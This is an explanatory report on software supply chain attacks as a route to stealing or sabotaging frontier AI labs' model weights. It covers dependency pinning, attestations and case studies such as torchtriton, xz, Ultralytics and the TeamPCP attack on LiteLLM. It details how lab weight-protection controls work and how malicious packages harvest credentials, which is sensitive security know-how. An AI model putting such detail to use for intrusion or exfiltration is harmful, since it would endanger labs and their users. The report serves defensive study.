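# Software dependencies and security updates as a way to attack frontier AI labs

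## What outside software does a frontier AI lab run, and how does it get in?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like nearly all software companies, they write only part of the code they run. The rest comes from open-source volunteers, cloud providers, chip makers and other companies. Much of it arrives as packages, which are bundles of code that each have a name and a version number and that a developer can install with one command. A package that a program needs in order to run is a *dependency* of that program. Developers usually install packages from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI for the programming language Python or npm for JavaScript.

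Outside code normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. Someone who slips malicious code into a popular package can therefore run that code inside every organisation that installs it, without breaking into any of them directly. This is called a software supply chain attack, and the tampered release is a *poisoned package*. At an AI lab, the worst outcomes are theft and sabotage. A thief would want the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Sabotage* means deliberately damaging or altering a training run, a model or the system that serves it.

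Installing a new version carries a risk, but refusing all updates creates a different one, because old versions accumulate publicly known flaws. Attackers learn about these flaws from the same security notices that defenders read.

### How much outside code there is

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) tried to measure how much outside software AI systems use. It divides the software behind an AI system into four layers. Data acquisition covers the programs that collect, clean and label training data. Training covers the frameworks in which researchers write the training program, mainly PyTorch and JAX, and NVIDIA's libraries for running it across many chips. Inference covers all the software that runs a finished model and answers users. The fourth layer, called the cross-cutting substrate, supports the other three and includes operating systems,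 build systems, monitoring tools, and the containers (sealed bundles holding a program and what it needs to run) in which most of this software runs.

They then filled every role in the four layers with open-source projects, 48 in all, and included a project only if a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The 48 projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning packages that their developers named. Including the packages that those dependencies need in turn, the total is 11,508. The projects that an operator chooses contain about 83 million lines of code, and the packages that come with them add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

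No lab runs exactly this stack. A large lab may well replace some of these projects with its own code, which would shrink the total. But Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and their map leaves out links that appear only when a program runs, such as its reliance on graphics drivers. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. The substrate matters most because it accounts for 51 million of the 83 million lines and most of the indirect dependencies, and because one bad component there can affect data, training and inference together.

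A few labs have confirmed using particular pieces of outside software. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, wrote that its training framework relies on PyTorch and that its inference engine builds on vLLM, an open-source inference server. Anyone can install vLLM with Python's standard installer or as a container (Red Hat, 2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists PyTorch and Triton, a language for programming graphics chips, among its references. This is weaker evidence, since a citation does not show what runs in OpenAI's clusters.

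### Five places where outside code runs

What an attacker gains from a poisoned package depends on where it runs and on which credentials (passwords, tokens, keys) lie within reach.

Engineers and researchers write code and try things out on their work computers. Packages arrive there constantly, both as parts of the lab's own programs and as dependencies of code editors, command-line tools and AI coding assistants. A developer's machine typically holds a login session for the company's code repositories, keys for cloud services and tokens for internal tools, which can give an attacker broad access. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the repositories accessible from two employees' affected computers contained code-signing certificates, which computers use to check that an application comes from its stated maker. Anthropic's *Activating AI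 Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures the company introduced alongside its model Claude Opus 4, lists employee devices and upstream dependencies among six routes of attack. One of the company's defences is an allowlist of programs that staff computers may run. This probably helps less against packages, because a Python or JavaScript package runs inside an interpreter that the list has to permit.

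The *build pipeline* (often called CI/CD) is the automated system that tests, builds, signs and releases software. It commonly installs dependencies afresh on a clean machine at every run, so it tends to install new releases early. It also needs broad access. Cesarano and Monperrus list credentials for package registries, model registries, container registries and production clusters, and note that a single pipeline may build containers, export models and deploy the settings of the servers that run them. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes limits on who may create, open or start the company's infrastructure pipelines, because secrets are available inside them. OpenAI also requires more than one person to approve code before it goes into use. Approval is a weak check on dependencies, though, because a reviewer who accepts an update usually sees a changed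 version number and not the thousands of lines of code behind it.

A training cluster is a large group of linked machines that compute a model's weights, often over weeks or months. Besides the training framework, its outside code includes chip drivers, communication libraries and a scheduler, which assigns work to machines. OpenAI used Kubernetes, an open-source system, for this. A training job usually holds credentials for reading training data and for writing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights in progress. It may also hold a key for a service that tracks experiments. The weights pass through the job's memory, so malicious code inside the job could access them without a storage password. It would still need a way to send them out, and in 2024 OpenAI's research machines could contact only addresses on an approved list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical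 capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company had since isolated untrusted workloads more strongly, reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

Inference servers load a finished model and compute answers for users. They normally hold credentials for fetching weights from storage, certificates for encrypted connections and keys to internal services such as logging. Users' conversations also pass through them. A lab cannot seal these servers off, because users have to be able to send requests to the machines that host the weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains this, and adds that researchers need weights on research machines to develop new models. The research and inference environments may share a lot of software. At OpenAI, one team manages Kubernetes clusters for both training and inference, according to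 a summary by ZenML, a software vendor, of a 2026 conference talk by two of the team's engineers.

On the systems that store weights, the outside code is mostly the cloud provider's storage service, the libraries that read and write files, and the software that manages keys and permissions. The important credentials are decryption keys and access grants. At OpenAI, access to storage containing weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. Anthropic requires an employee to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent. It has also begun to impose an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Weights are very large files, so a low enough cap would make copying them out slow and easier to notice.

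The two-person rules apply to people, but training jobs and inference servers presumably use machine accounts for which nobody approves each request, because a training job has to save checkpoints at any hour and an inference server has to load weights whenever it restarts. A poisoned package inside such a job would have the machine account's permissions.

### From the author to the cluster

An imaginary Python package called rowreader reads tables of data. Its author changes the source code in a public repository. The project's build pipeline turns that source into a release file and uploads it to the PyPI registry, which makes it available almost at once, without anyone there reading the code first.

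The lab's machines don't have to contact PyPI themselves. Many large organisations run a *package mirror*, an internal copy of public registries from which their machines install packages. When a machine requests a release that the mirror lacks, the mirror fetches it from PyPI, keeps a copy and passes it on. In a July security notice, OpenAI (2026) described a test environment that was allowed to use the network only to install packages through such a system, a third-party product called Artifactory. A mirror lets a lab cut machines off from the internet and still supply them with software. It also gives the security team one place to scan, delay or block releases. The protection comes from these controls, so a mirror that passes on every new release within seconds filters out nothing. A mirror that keeps old copies can also go on supplying a poisoned release after the registry has deleted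 it.

Next, the lab's build pipeline installs rowreader from the mirror into a container image, the stored template from which containers start. When a researcher launches a training job, the scheduler has each machine in the job load that image, so one installation can put the package on thousands of machines.

The lab's staff may well never have heard of rowreader. Their data-loading program might name only one library, which needs a second, which needs rowreader. Containers make these indirect dependencies harder to see, because developers build images on top of other images. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no single list contains all the dependencies in such an image. They add that NVIDIA's ready-made images often serve as the base for both training and inference, so one patch from NVIDIA changes both environments at once.

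### Versions, hashes and signatures

A developer can specify a dependency loosely or exactly. With a floating specification, such as "any version 2", the installer picks the newest matching release at the time of installation. *Pinning* fixes the dependency to one exact version or file. Pinning only the packages that a developer has named would leave the indirect dependencies floating, so package managers can write a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, usually with a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes whenever the file does. If someone replaces the file for an existing version, an installer that checks hashes will reject it.

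A matching hash proves only that the file is the same one as before, and that file may already have been harmful. A developer who writes a new lockfile on the day of a malicious release pins the malicious version.

The same distinction applies to build pipelines, which often borrow ready-made steps, called "actions" on GitHub, from public repositories. A pipeline can refer to a step by a tag, which is a label such as "v3", or by a commit hash, which always identifies the same exact version of the code. Whoever controls the repository can move a tag to different code at any time. In May 2026 attackers hijacked every tag of an action called issues-helper. On his personal blog, Stéphane Robert advised users to pin the hash of a main-branch commit from before 18 May and not to copy a hash from a tag.

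A *waiting period* is a rule that nobody in the organisation may install a release until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that someone else will find any malicious code first. One common setting for this is called minimumReleaseAge. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) traced one exposure to a pipeline that used a floating tag and had no waiting period.

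A *provenance attestation* is a signed record of which source code and build pipeline produced a package. It should expose a file that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password, but it is much less useful when the attacker has taken over the real maintainer's identity or the real pipeline. The software blog Adventures in Nodeland wrote that even with signed provenance, the malicious release of Axios, a JavaScript package, would have carried the real maintainer's confirmation, because the attacker was acting as that person. In the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, the poisoned releases came out of the project's own legitimate release pipeline, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, a notice from Thailand's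 computer emergency team, stated that the malware could reportedly create valid attestations at Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for grading how trustworthy a build is. Anthropic uses SLSA in its own build pipeline. SLSA is still worth using because it blocks the simpler attack using a stolen password, but a valid signature is poor evidence that a release is safe.

### The same program, installed a day apart

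Suppose two teams run the same program, which needs rowreader. Version 2.4.1 has been public for a month. The first team's specification accepts any 2.x version, and the second team's lockfile pins 2.4.1. On Monday at noon, each team sets up a machine, and the two machines end up with identical software.

On Monday night an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes version 2.4.2 with malicious code in it. At noon on Tuesday each team sets up another machine with the same command as before and no changes to its own code. The first team's installer finds 2.4.2, which fits the specification, and installs it. The malicious code can now use any credentials on that machine. The second team's installer fetches 2.4.1 again. That evening the registry deletes the bad release.

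The drawback of pinning appears on Thursday, when a researcher announces a serious flaw in 2.4.1. The author, back in control of the account, publishes 2.4.3 to fix it. On Friday both teams set up a third machine. The table adds a third team, which uses a floating version with a seven-day waiting period.

| Team's rule | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating version | 2.4.1 | 2.4.2, poisoned | 2.4.3, repaired |
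| Pinned version | 2.4.1 | 2.4.1 | 2.4.1, known flaw |
| Floating version, seven-day wait | 2.4.1 | 2.4.1 | 2.4.1, known flaw |

The team with the seven-day wait will get the repair the following Thursday, or sooner if somebody makes an exception. The pinned team will get it when somebody edits the lockfile, which could be the same afternoon or the next year. The floating team will install the repaired version on Friday, but the credentials that the attacker copied on Tuesday will stay useful until the team replaces them.

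The table covers only new installations. The machines from Monday still run 2.4.1 under all three rules, because a floating specification takes effect only when someone installs the software again. A server last rebuilt two months ago still runs the versions installed then, whatever its specification allows.

### Too soon and too late

Updating quickly protects a lab from known flaws but exposes it to newly poisoned packages, and waiting does the reverse. A lab can't tell from a version change such as 2.4.2 to 2.4.3 whether the new release fixes a flaw or contains malicious code.

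When a lab installs a poisoned package, it brings the attacker's code inside, and that code may run as soon as installation begins. To exploit a known flaw, the attacker still has to reach the flawed program. That may be easy if the program answers requests from the internet, but if it reads only the lab's own files inside a closed cluster, the attacker may need to be inside already. The age of a version is therefore a rough measure of danger, and a lab that knows which of its programs outsiders can reach can take longer to update the others.

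Even careful teams can be late in installing security updates. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) collected 312,868 security-related discussions from AI projects on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In a sample of 753 sorted by hand, incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems. AI software is tightly coupled (a given release of PyTorch is built for particular versions of NVIDIA's libraries), so a repair to one package can force changes to several others, and a team halfway through a long training run has good reason to put that off. The paper also cites a finding that disclosure through public vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days. A scanner that checks a lab's packages against those databases will miss a flaw until it is listed.

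Updating does not always remove a weakness. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, give the example of Keras, a library for building neural networks, which kept an older, unsafe way of loading models so that it could still open old files. A *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, has no update to install, so labs have to rely on isolation and monitoring instead.

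### What labs publish about their software

Frontier AI labs have published very little about the outside software they run. OpenAI described the architecture of its research clusters in 2024 but wrote that details of its detection controls were "intentionally withheld". Anthropic mentions dependency scanning, package verification and a secure build pipeline in two sentences. Neither account includes packages, versions or how long the company takes to install an update. Leaving these out is reasonable, since a full inventory would help an attacker choose a target.

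Outside pressure for disclosure has focused on things other than software dependencies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of how open AI developers are, scores developers on whether they disclose their measures against theft of weights. Its "model dependencies" indicator covers the other models from which a model derives, not software packages. Labs occasionally reveal more by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of its coding assistant Claude Code through npm, about 513,000 lines according to VentureBeat. But customers install Claude Code on their own machines, so its code is a poor guide to what runs in a training cluster.

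Outsiders therefore have to infer most of what they can say about labs' exposure from the open-source tools that labs probably use or from incidents that labs have disclosed. The open-source tools are an imperfect guide because a flaw in the public version of vLLM, for example, may be absent from a lab's modified copy or may remain there longer. Disclosed incidents over-represent cases that customers would have noticed anyway. OpenAI had to explain the Axios and TanStack incidents publicly because Mac users needed to update their applications. It would not have had that reason to disclose a poisoned package that reached only a research cluster.

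## What did the xz backdoor and the early PyPI attacks show?

Open-source projects usually investigate attacks on themselves in public, so outsiders can learn far more about them than about events inside an AI lab. Three attacks from before 2026 are unusually well documented. The first hit test builds of PyTorch in December 2022. The second, disclosed in March 2024, hit xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The third hit Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision, in December 2024.

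The attackers got in by different routes, so a control that blocks one may not stop the others. The PyTorch attacker registered an unclaimed package name on PyPI. The Ultralytics attacker got into the project's build pipeline. The xz attacker became a maintainer, with the right to accept changes and publish releases.

### PyTorch's nightly builds: a borrowed name

PyTorch publishes a nightly build, a daily snapshot of its newest code, alongside its stable releases. In 2022 the Linux nightly build needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own package index and not on PyPI. Someone registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a working copy with malicious code added. When developers installed the nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, pip downloaded the PyPI copy instead of the real one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. Smith and Ingram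 explain that it arises when a user tells pip to search an extra index alongside PyPI.

The project's advisory of 31 December (PyTorch, 2022) covers anyone who installed the Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December. Stable releases were unaffected. The team learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December, then withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, switched to a dependency with a new name and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

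The malicious code collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and tokens), the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it could not have copied a large model's weights. But an intruder who wanted the weights would probably need login keys first, and those were small enough for the code to copy.

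Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* reports 2,386 downloads of the malicious package. The number of victims is unknown. One organisation can download a package many times, and according to PyTorch the malicious code ran only if a program explicitly loaded the triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default.

The uploader later claimed to be a security researcher. According to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, the uploader claimed to have told Facebook about the problem on 29 December and to have filed reports with other companies through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) records that the uploader also said the collected data had been deleted. A thief would be unlikely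 to file such reports. But TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* pointed out that the code was obfuscated and used known tricks for avoiding analysis, which a researcher would hardly need. Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos objected that the stolen data was scrambled rather than properly encrypted when it was sent, so others on the network path could have read it. Affected users had good reason to replace their keys, whatever the uploader's motive.

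### PyTorch's and TensorFlow's build machines

The torchtriton attack affected only users of PyTorch's nightly builds. In the summer of 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski found that an attacker could have tampered with the official releases too.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, and the project's build pipeline will often test the proposal automatically. PyTorch ran some of these tests on its own machines, without a maintainer's approval if the proposer had contributed before. It also reused the machines for later jobs, so an outsider's code could still be there when a job with more powerful credentials ran.

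According to Stawinski's first-hand account, carried by PyCoder's Weekly, the two researchers obtained credentials for uploading PyTorch releases to GitHub and to Amazon's cloud storage. Other credentials gave them access to more than 93 of the project's repositories, with administrative rights over several. As proof, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a published release. They could also delete the logs of their own activity, so a lack of traces is weak evidence that nobody had gained the same access before them.

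Khan and Stawinski reported the weakness to Meta, where PyTorch began, on 9 August 2023, and Meta told them on 16 October that it considered the issue mitigated. They disagreed, and the exchange continued into December, when Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. The project had been warned earlier that year, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of its build machines and received $10,000 for reporting it. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* lists the standard remedies, which are to run each job on a new, isolated build machine and to require approval for every change from outside. PyTorch chose other controls instead of universal approval, and Stawinski wrote that he had not studied them enough to judge them.

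TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, had a similar weakness. According to Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, an attacker could have published malicious releases on both GitHub and PyPI. The researchers did not carry out the attack because it might have disrupted Google's systems. They reported the weakness on 1 August 2023, and Google fixed it that month by requiring approval for all outside proposals. TensorFlow also limited the credentials on those machines to read-only access.

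Praetorian, a security company, argues that AI projects are especially prone to this problem. Their tests often need more computing power than GitHub's build machines offer, so the projects attach their own machines and have to secure them.

### Ultralytics: a poisoned build pipeline

Sixteen months after those reports, an attacker poisoned the AI package Ultralytics through its build pipeline. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes four malicious releases in two rounds.

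In the first round, the attacker tampered with a cache, a store of files that the project's pipeline reused between builds. The pipeline then put the malicious code into the finished package, although the source code on GitHub remained clean. In the second round, the attacker uploaded packages with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked, which required no access to the build. Ultralytics had probably stopped needing that token when it adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads directly from a named build pipeline and issues it a short-lived credential each time.

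The code mined cryptocurrency on its victims' machines. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users found it, some by noticing that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub and another by seeing processor use jump to 100%. The attack ran from 4 to 7 December, and the malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). Such attacks probably tend to take longer to discover than this one did, because mining makes a machine visibly busy. Code that copied a few keys and stopped would have given users much less to notice.

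Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that the release Ultralytics published to fix the problem was also poisoned, so users who updated promptly to escape the attack installed it again. The attacker had also used a flaw similar to one already reported in another of the organisation's repositories.

### xz: a trusted maintainer

Lasse Collin began designing the xz file format in 2005 and was still maintaining the software, unpaid, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small patch on 29 October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what followed. Jia Tan's early patches look harmless even in hindsight. From April 2022, two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over to a new maintainer.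 Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, which suggests that someone invented both identities for the purpose. Collin replied that xz was a hobby project and his time was limited, and in June he described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the xz code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several GitHub projects. A suspicious reader might have flagged a few of them, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such a record is still hard to tell from an enthusiastic volunteer's.

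The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added the hidden program to the public repository inside files that looked like test data. These files did nothing without a script that was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that a maintainer prepares for each version. Jia Tan published this archive as version 5.6.0 on 24 February. Release archives often contain build scripts that are missing from the repository, so an extra one was not suspicious. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble complete operating systems, built their xz packages from the archive.

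The backdoor targeted the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely over SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections. That program doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified it to load a system library that in turn loaded xz. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on an affected machine without logging in. It couldn't do this on distributions that hadn't modified the program, such as Arch Linux.

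Andres Freund, a programmer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He had also seen errors from a memory-checking tool, and he traced both problems to xz. He alerted the distributions privately on 28 March and posted a public warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release.

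By then the bad versions had reached Debian's "unstable" and "testing" editions, Fedora's development edition and the beta of Fedora 40. Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted them, and mostly in pre-release versions. The potential reach was much greater. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, though this backdoor threatened only machines that accepted SSH logins.

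The attacker had been trying to get Linux distributions to adopt the new version quickly. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40, an apparently invented person asked Debian to update, and Jia Tan filed the same request with Ubuntu on the day of Freund's private warning. These looked to the recipients like ordinary requests to keep software current. The attacker may have been hurrying because another developer had proposed on 29 February that the system library stop loading xz, which would have disabled the backdoor by accident.

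The attacker's final aim is unknown because nobody has seen the commands the attacker planned to send, as Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) noted soon after the disclosure. Debian rebuilt its build machines as a precaution. Collin published clean releases on 29 May, according to the project's own statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024).

### What would have stopped them

| | PyTorch nightly | Ultralytics | xz |
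|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Unclaimed name on PyPI | Build pipeline, then an old token | Maintainer's rights |
| Time until discovery | About five days | Hours (over 12 until removal) | 34 days |
| Discovered by | Unclear; the uploader claims to have reported it | Users | One developer investigating slow logins |
| Attacker's aim | Keys and files, allegedly for research | Cryptocurrency | Hidden access to servers |

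A seven-day waiting period for PyPI packages would have kept out torchtriton and probably all four Ultralytics releases. Even a month's wait would not have stopped the xz backdoor. Most Linux users were protected from it because distributions take months to move software from test editions to stable ones. That delay worked only because Freund was running a test edition and investigated a half-second slowdown.

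Pinning with hashes gives a similar result. An installer that checked for the real torchtriton's hash would have rejected the fake package, and a lockfile written before December 2024 would have kept Ultralytics at a clean version. Pinning would have protected a team from the xz backdoor only until its next routine update.

An installer that required provenance attestations would have rejected the second round of packages in the Ultralytics attack, which had none. It would have accepted the first round, which had genuine attestations because they were built in the project's real pipeline. PyPI expects attacks like the second round to become less effective once installation tools check for attestations. The first-round attestations still helped investigators, who could infer from them that the problem was in the source code or the build and not a stolen password. For torchtriton, the installer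 would also have needed to check that the attestation came from the expected publisher, since a stranger can truthfully attest to having built a package.

Checking signatures didn't protect against the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was authorized to sign releases and signed the malicious ones. Building from the public repository would have kept the backdoor inactive, since the script that activated it was never there. Arch Linux switched to this method on the day of Freund's private warning. It's a good practice, but an attacker with a maintainer's rights could put the script in the repository and hope that nobody reads it closely.

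*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes having several people review each module and testing its behaviour in a sandbox before certifying it. This would have made Jia Tan's job harder, but how much harder depends on who the reviewers are, because the attacker apparently had several invented identities and might have used one as a reviewer.

The remaining control is isolation, which limits the damage after a bad package gets in. The xz attacker needed to connect to the victim's machine, so a cluster that accepts SSH logins only from an internal network would have been safe from anyone without access to that network. A mining program earns nothing if it cannot connect to the internet. The torchtriton code would be harder to contain because it sent data out disguised as domain-name lookups, which a network may allow even when it blocks ordinary web traffic.

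### Whether any of this reached AI labs

The accounts by PyTorch, PyPI and Freund do not name a frontier lab as a victim. They could hardly have done so, because a registry can count downloads but has no record of what happens on the machines that download the packages.

The torchtriton case comes closest to showing that such an attack reached an AI lab. If the uploader did report to companies through HackerOne, some of the collected data presumably came from those companies' machines, but the companies remain unnamed. The message to Facebook does not show that Meta was affected, because Meta was the obvious place to report a PyTorch problem anyway. AI researchers are among the people most likely to install nightly builds, so a lab employee could plausibly have made one of the 2,386 downloads, though the Christmas holidays would have made this less likely.

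The xz backdoor was unlikely to reach a training cluster, because operators of large clusters tend to run stable Linux releases, which did not yet include the backdoored versions. An engineer's own computer running a Fedora beta would have been more exposed. Ultralytics makes tools for recognising objects in images, so the big labs may have had little use for them in language-model work, although a team that labels or filters images could have used them.

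The build-machine research is more worrying for labs than the three attacks, even though nobody is known to have maliciously exploited the weaknesses it found. A poisoned stable release of PyTorch would have reached people who avoid nightly builds, and training jobs as well as laptops. The 2026 attacks that reached AI companies also used build pipelines and the credentials inside them.

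## How did a hacked security scanner lead to a breach at an AI labs' contractor?

In March 2026 a criminal group, TeamPCP, put malicious code into Trivy, a program that many companies run to look for known flaws in their own software. One of those companies makes LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models. Five days later the group used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. A week after that, Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to large AI companies, acknowledged a breach connected with the attack on LiteLLM. An AI lab's data could have been at risk even if the lab ran neither Trivy nor LiteLLM on its own machines.

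### What LiteLLM does

Each AI provider has its own interface, so a company that uses several would normally have to write separate code for each. LiteLLM gives the company's programs a single interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, including models the company runs itself. Many teams set it up as a gateway, a server that forwards all their requests to AI models, so they can control budgets and keep logs in one place.

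The gateway needs a provider's key to forward requests to that provider, so it holds the keys for all of them. That is why an AI system's most valuable keys tend to be there, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cloud credentials are often nearby too, because Amazon and other cloud companies sell access to AI models through ordinary cloud accounts.

Many organisations have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that other tools, including frameworks for building AI agents, can install it as an indirect dependency. A frontier lab probably has little need for LiteLLM when using its own models, although a team that compares them with competitors' models might find it useful. Contractors that work with several labs' models seem more likely to use it.

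### From Trivy to LiteLLM

TeamPCP published the poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March through a service account, which belongs to an automated process rather than a person. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026), an investigation for Boost Security, reports that the group also moved 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's ready-made step for GitHub pipelines to malicious code. Pipelines that used one of those tags instead of a commit hash would have run that code.

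LiteLLM's build pipeline routinely ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three causes of what followed. The company had not pinned Trivy, all steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanently stored there, where any step could read them. Proulx found more than 230 secrets that the security-testing job could access, including database addresses, cloud keys and keys for the AI providers that LiteLLM connects to.

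A security tool can be an unusually dangerous dependency. Teams tend to give a scanner broad access because it has to read a lot of code, and they like to keep it current because an outdated scanner misses new flaws. But Trivy didn't need LiteLLM's PyPI password to read its code, and LiteLLM didn't need the latest version of Trivy to catch new flaws. Only the list of known flaws has to be current, so a team can update that list daily while pinning the scanner itself to a fixed version.

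The route from Trivy to LiteLLM's credentials is less certain than most accounts suggest. Proulx checked logs from the security-testing job and found that every sampled run between 19 and 24 March had used the previous, clean version of Trivy. LiteLLM didn't use the GitHub step with the hijacked tags either. If the attackers did get in through Trivy, somebody at LiteLLM may have run the compromised version on their own computer, or another job may have fetched it.

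Proulx wrote on the day of the attack. Dholakia and Jaff wrote about three days later, with access to their own systems, and still described the Trivy explanation only as their current understanding. They had brought in Mandiant, Google's security company, to confirm it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to Trivy without such caution, but PyPI was working with LiteLLM's team and may have taken the explanation from them, so the agreement between these sources is weak confirmation. The explanation remains likely mainly because the same group attacked both projects within five days and left similar taunts.

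### The morning of 24 March

TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to the security company Integrity360. Both versions searched for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, so a machine with the package installed was exposed even if nobody used LiteLLM on it.

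The group uploaded both files directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build pipeline, and neither had a matching release on GitHub. An installer that required a provenance attestation from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected them, though LiteLLM would first have had to publish such attestations.

A programming mistake exposed the attack. Version 1.82.8 kept starting copies of itself until it crashed the machine of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. McMahon worked out the cause with the help of an AI model and published the transcript (Willison, 2026). The xz backdoor and the Ultralytics miner were also discovered because they put a visible load on somebody's machine.

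Somebody posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. The attackers already controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, and they used it to close the warning 61 minutes later. They also filled the thread with automated comments. Proulx counted 293 meaningless replies out of 334, posted from 123 accounts, most of which seemed to belong to real developers whose logins TeamPCP had stolen. A security team that checked the page around lunchtime would have seen a closed report and replies that appeared to come from satisfied users. Within minutes of closing the warning, the attackers also made 70 of the company's private repositories public, some of which held the configurations of customers' systems.

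### How long, and how many users

PyPI reported that the two versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them, meaning it stopped offering them for installation. LiteLLM put the figure at about 40 minutes. Both accounts are first-hand, but PyPI runs the registry and so has the better records. LiteLLM's figure is also inconsistent with the timing of the first warnings, because the public warning appeared 69 minutes after the first upload and PyPI received its first report about ten minutes later. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to England's health service, gave a second-hand quarantine time of 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 to check their systems.

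Download estimates vary even more. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000, and PyPI later counted over 119,000. InfoQ referred to a single compromised version, which may explain part of the gap. PyPI's count is again preferable.

PyPI also used its count to estimate how many installations were unpinned, meaning they accepted whatever release was newest. People and pipelines install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times in a normal week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. During the attack, they downloaded the bad versions nearly 800 times a minute, which suggests that between 40% and 50% of installations were unpinned. This assumes that a Tuesday morning is about as busy as the weekly average, which may be somewhat off, but even a third would be a lot for a package that runs where so many keys are stored.

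As with torchtriton, the number of downloads doesn't show how many victims there were. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines, in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Australian police have estimated that TeamPCP compromised more than 1,000 organisations in its whole campaign, of which LiteLLM was only one part. The two estimates may measure different things, since an organisation can install a poisoned package without anyone later using its credentials. The police estimate seems safer to cite because it comes from a criminal investigation.

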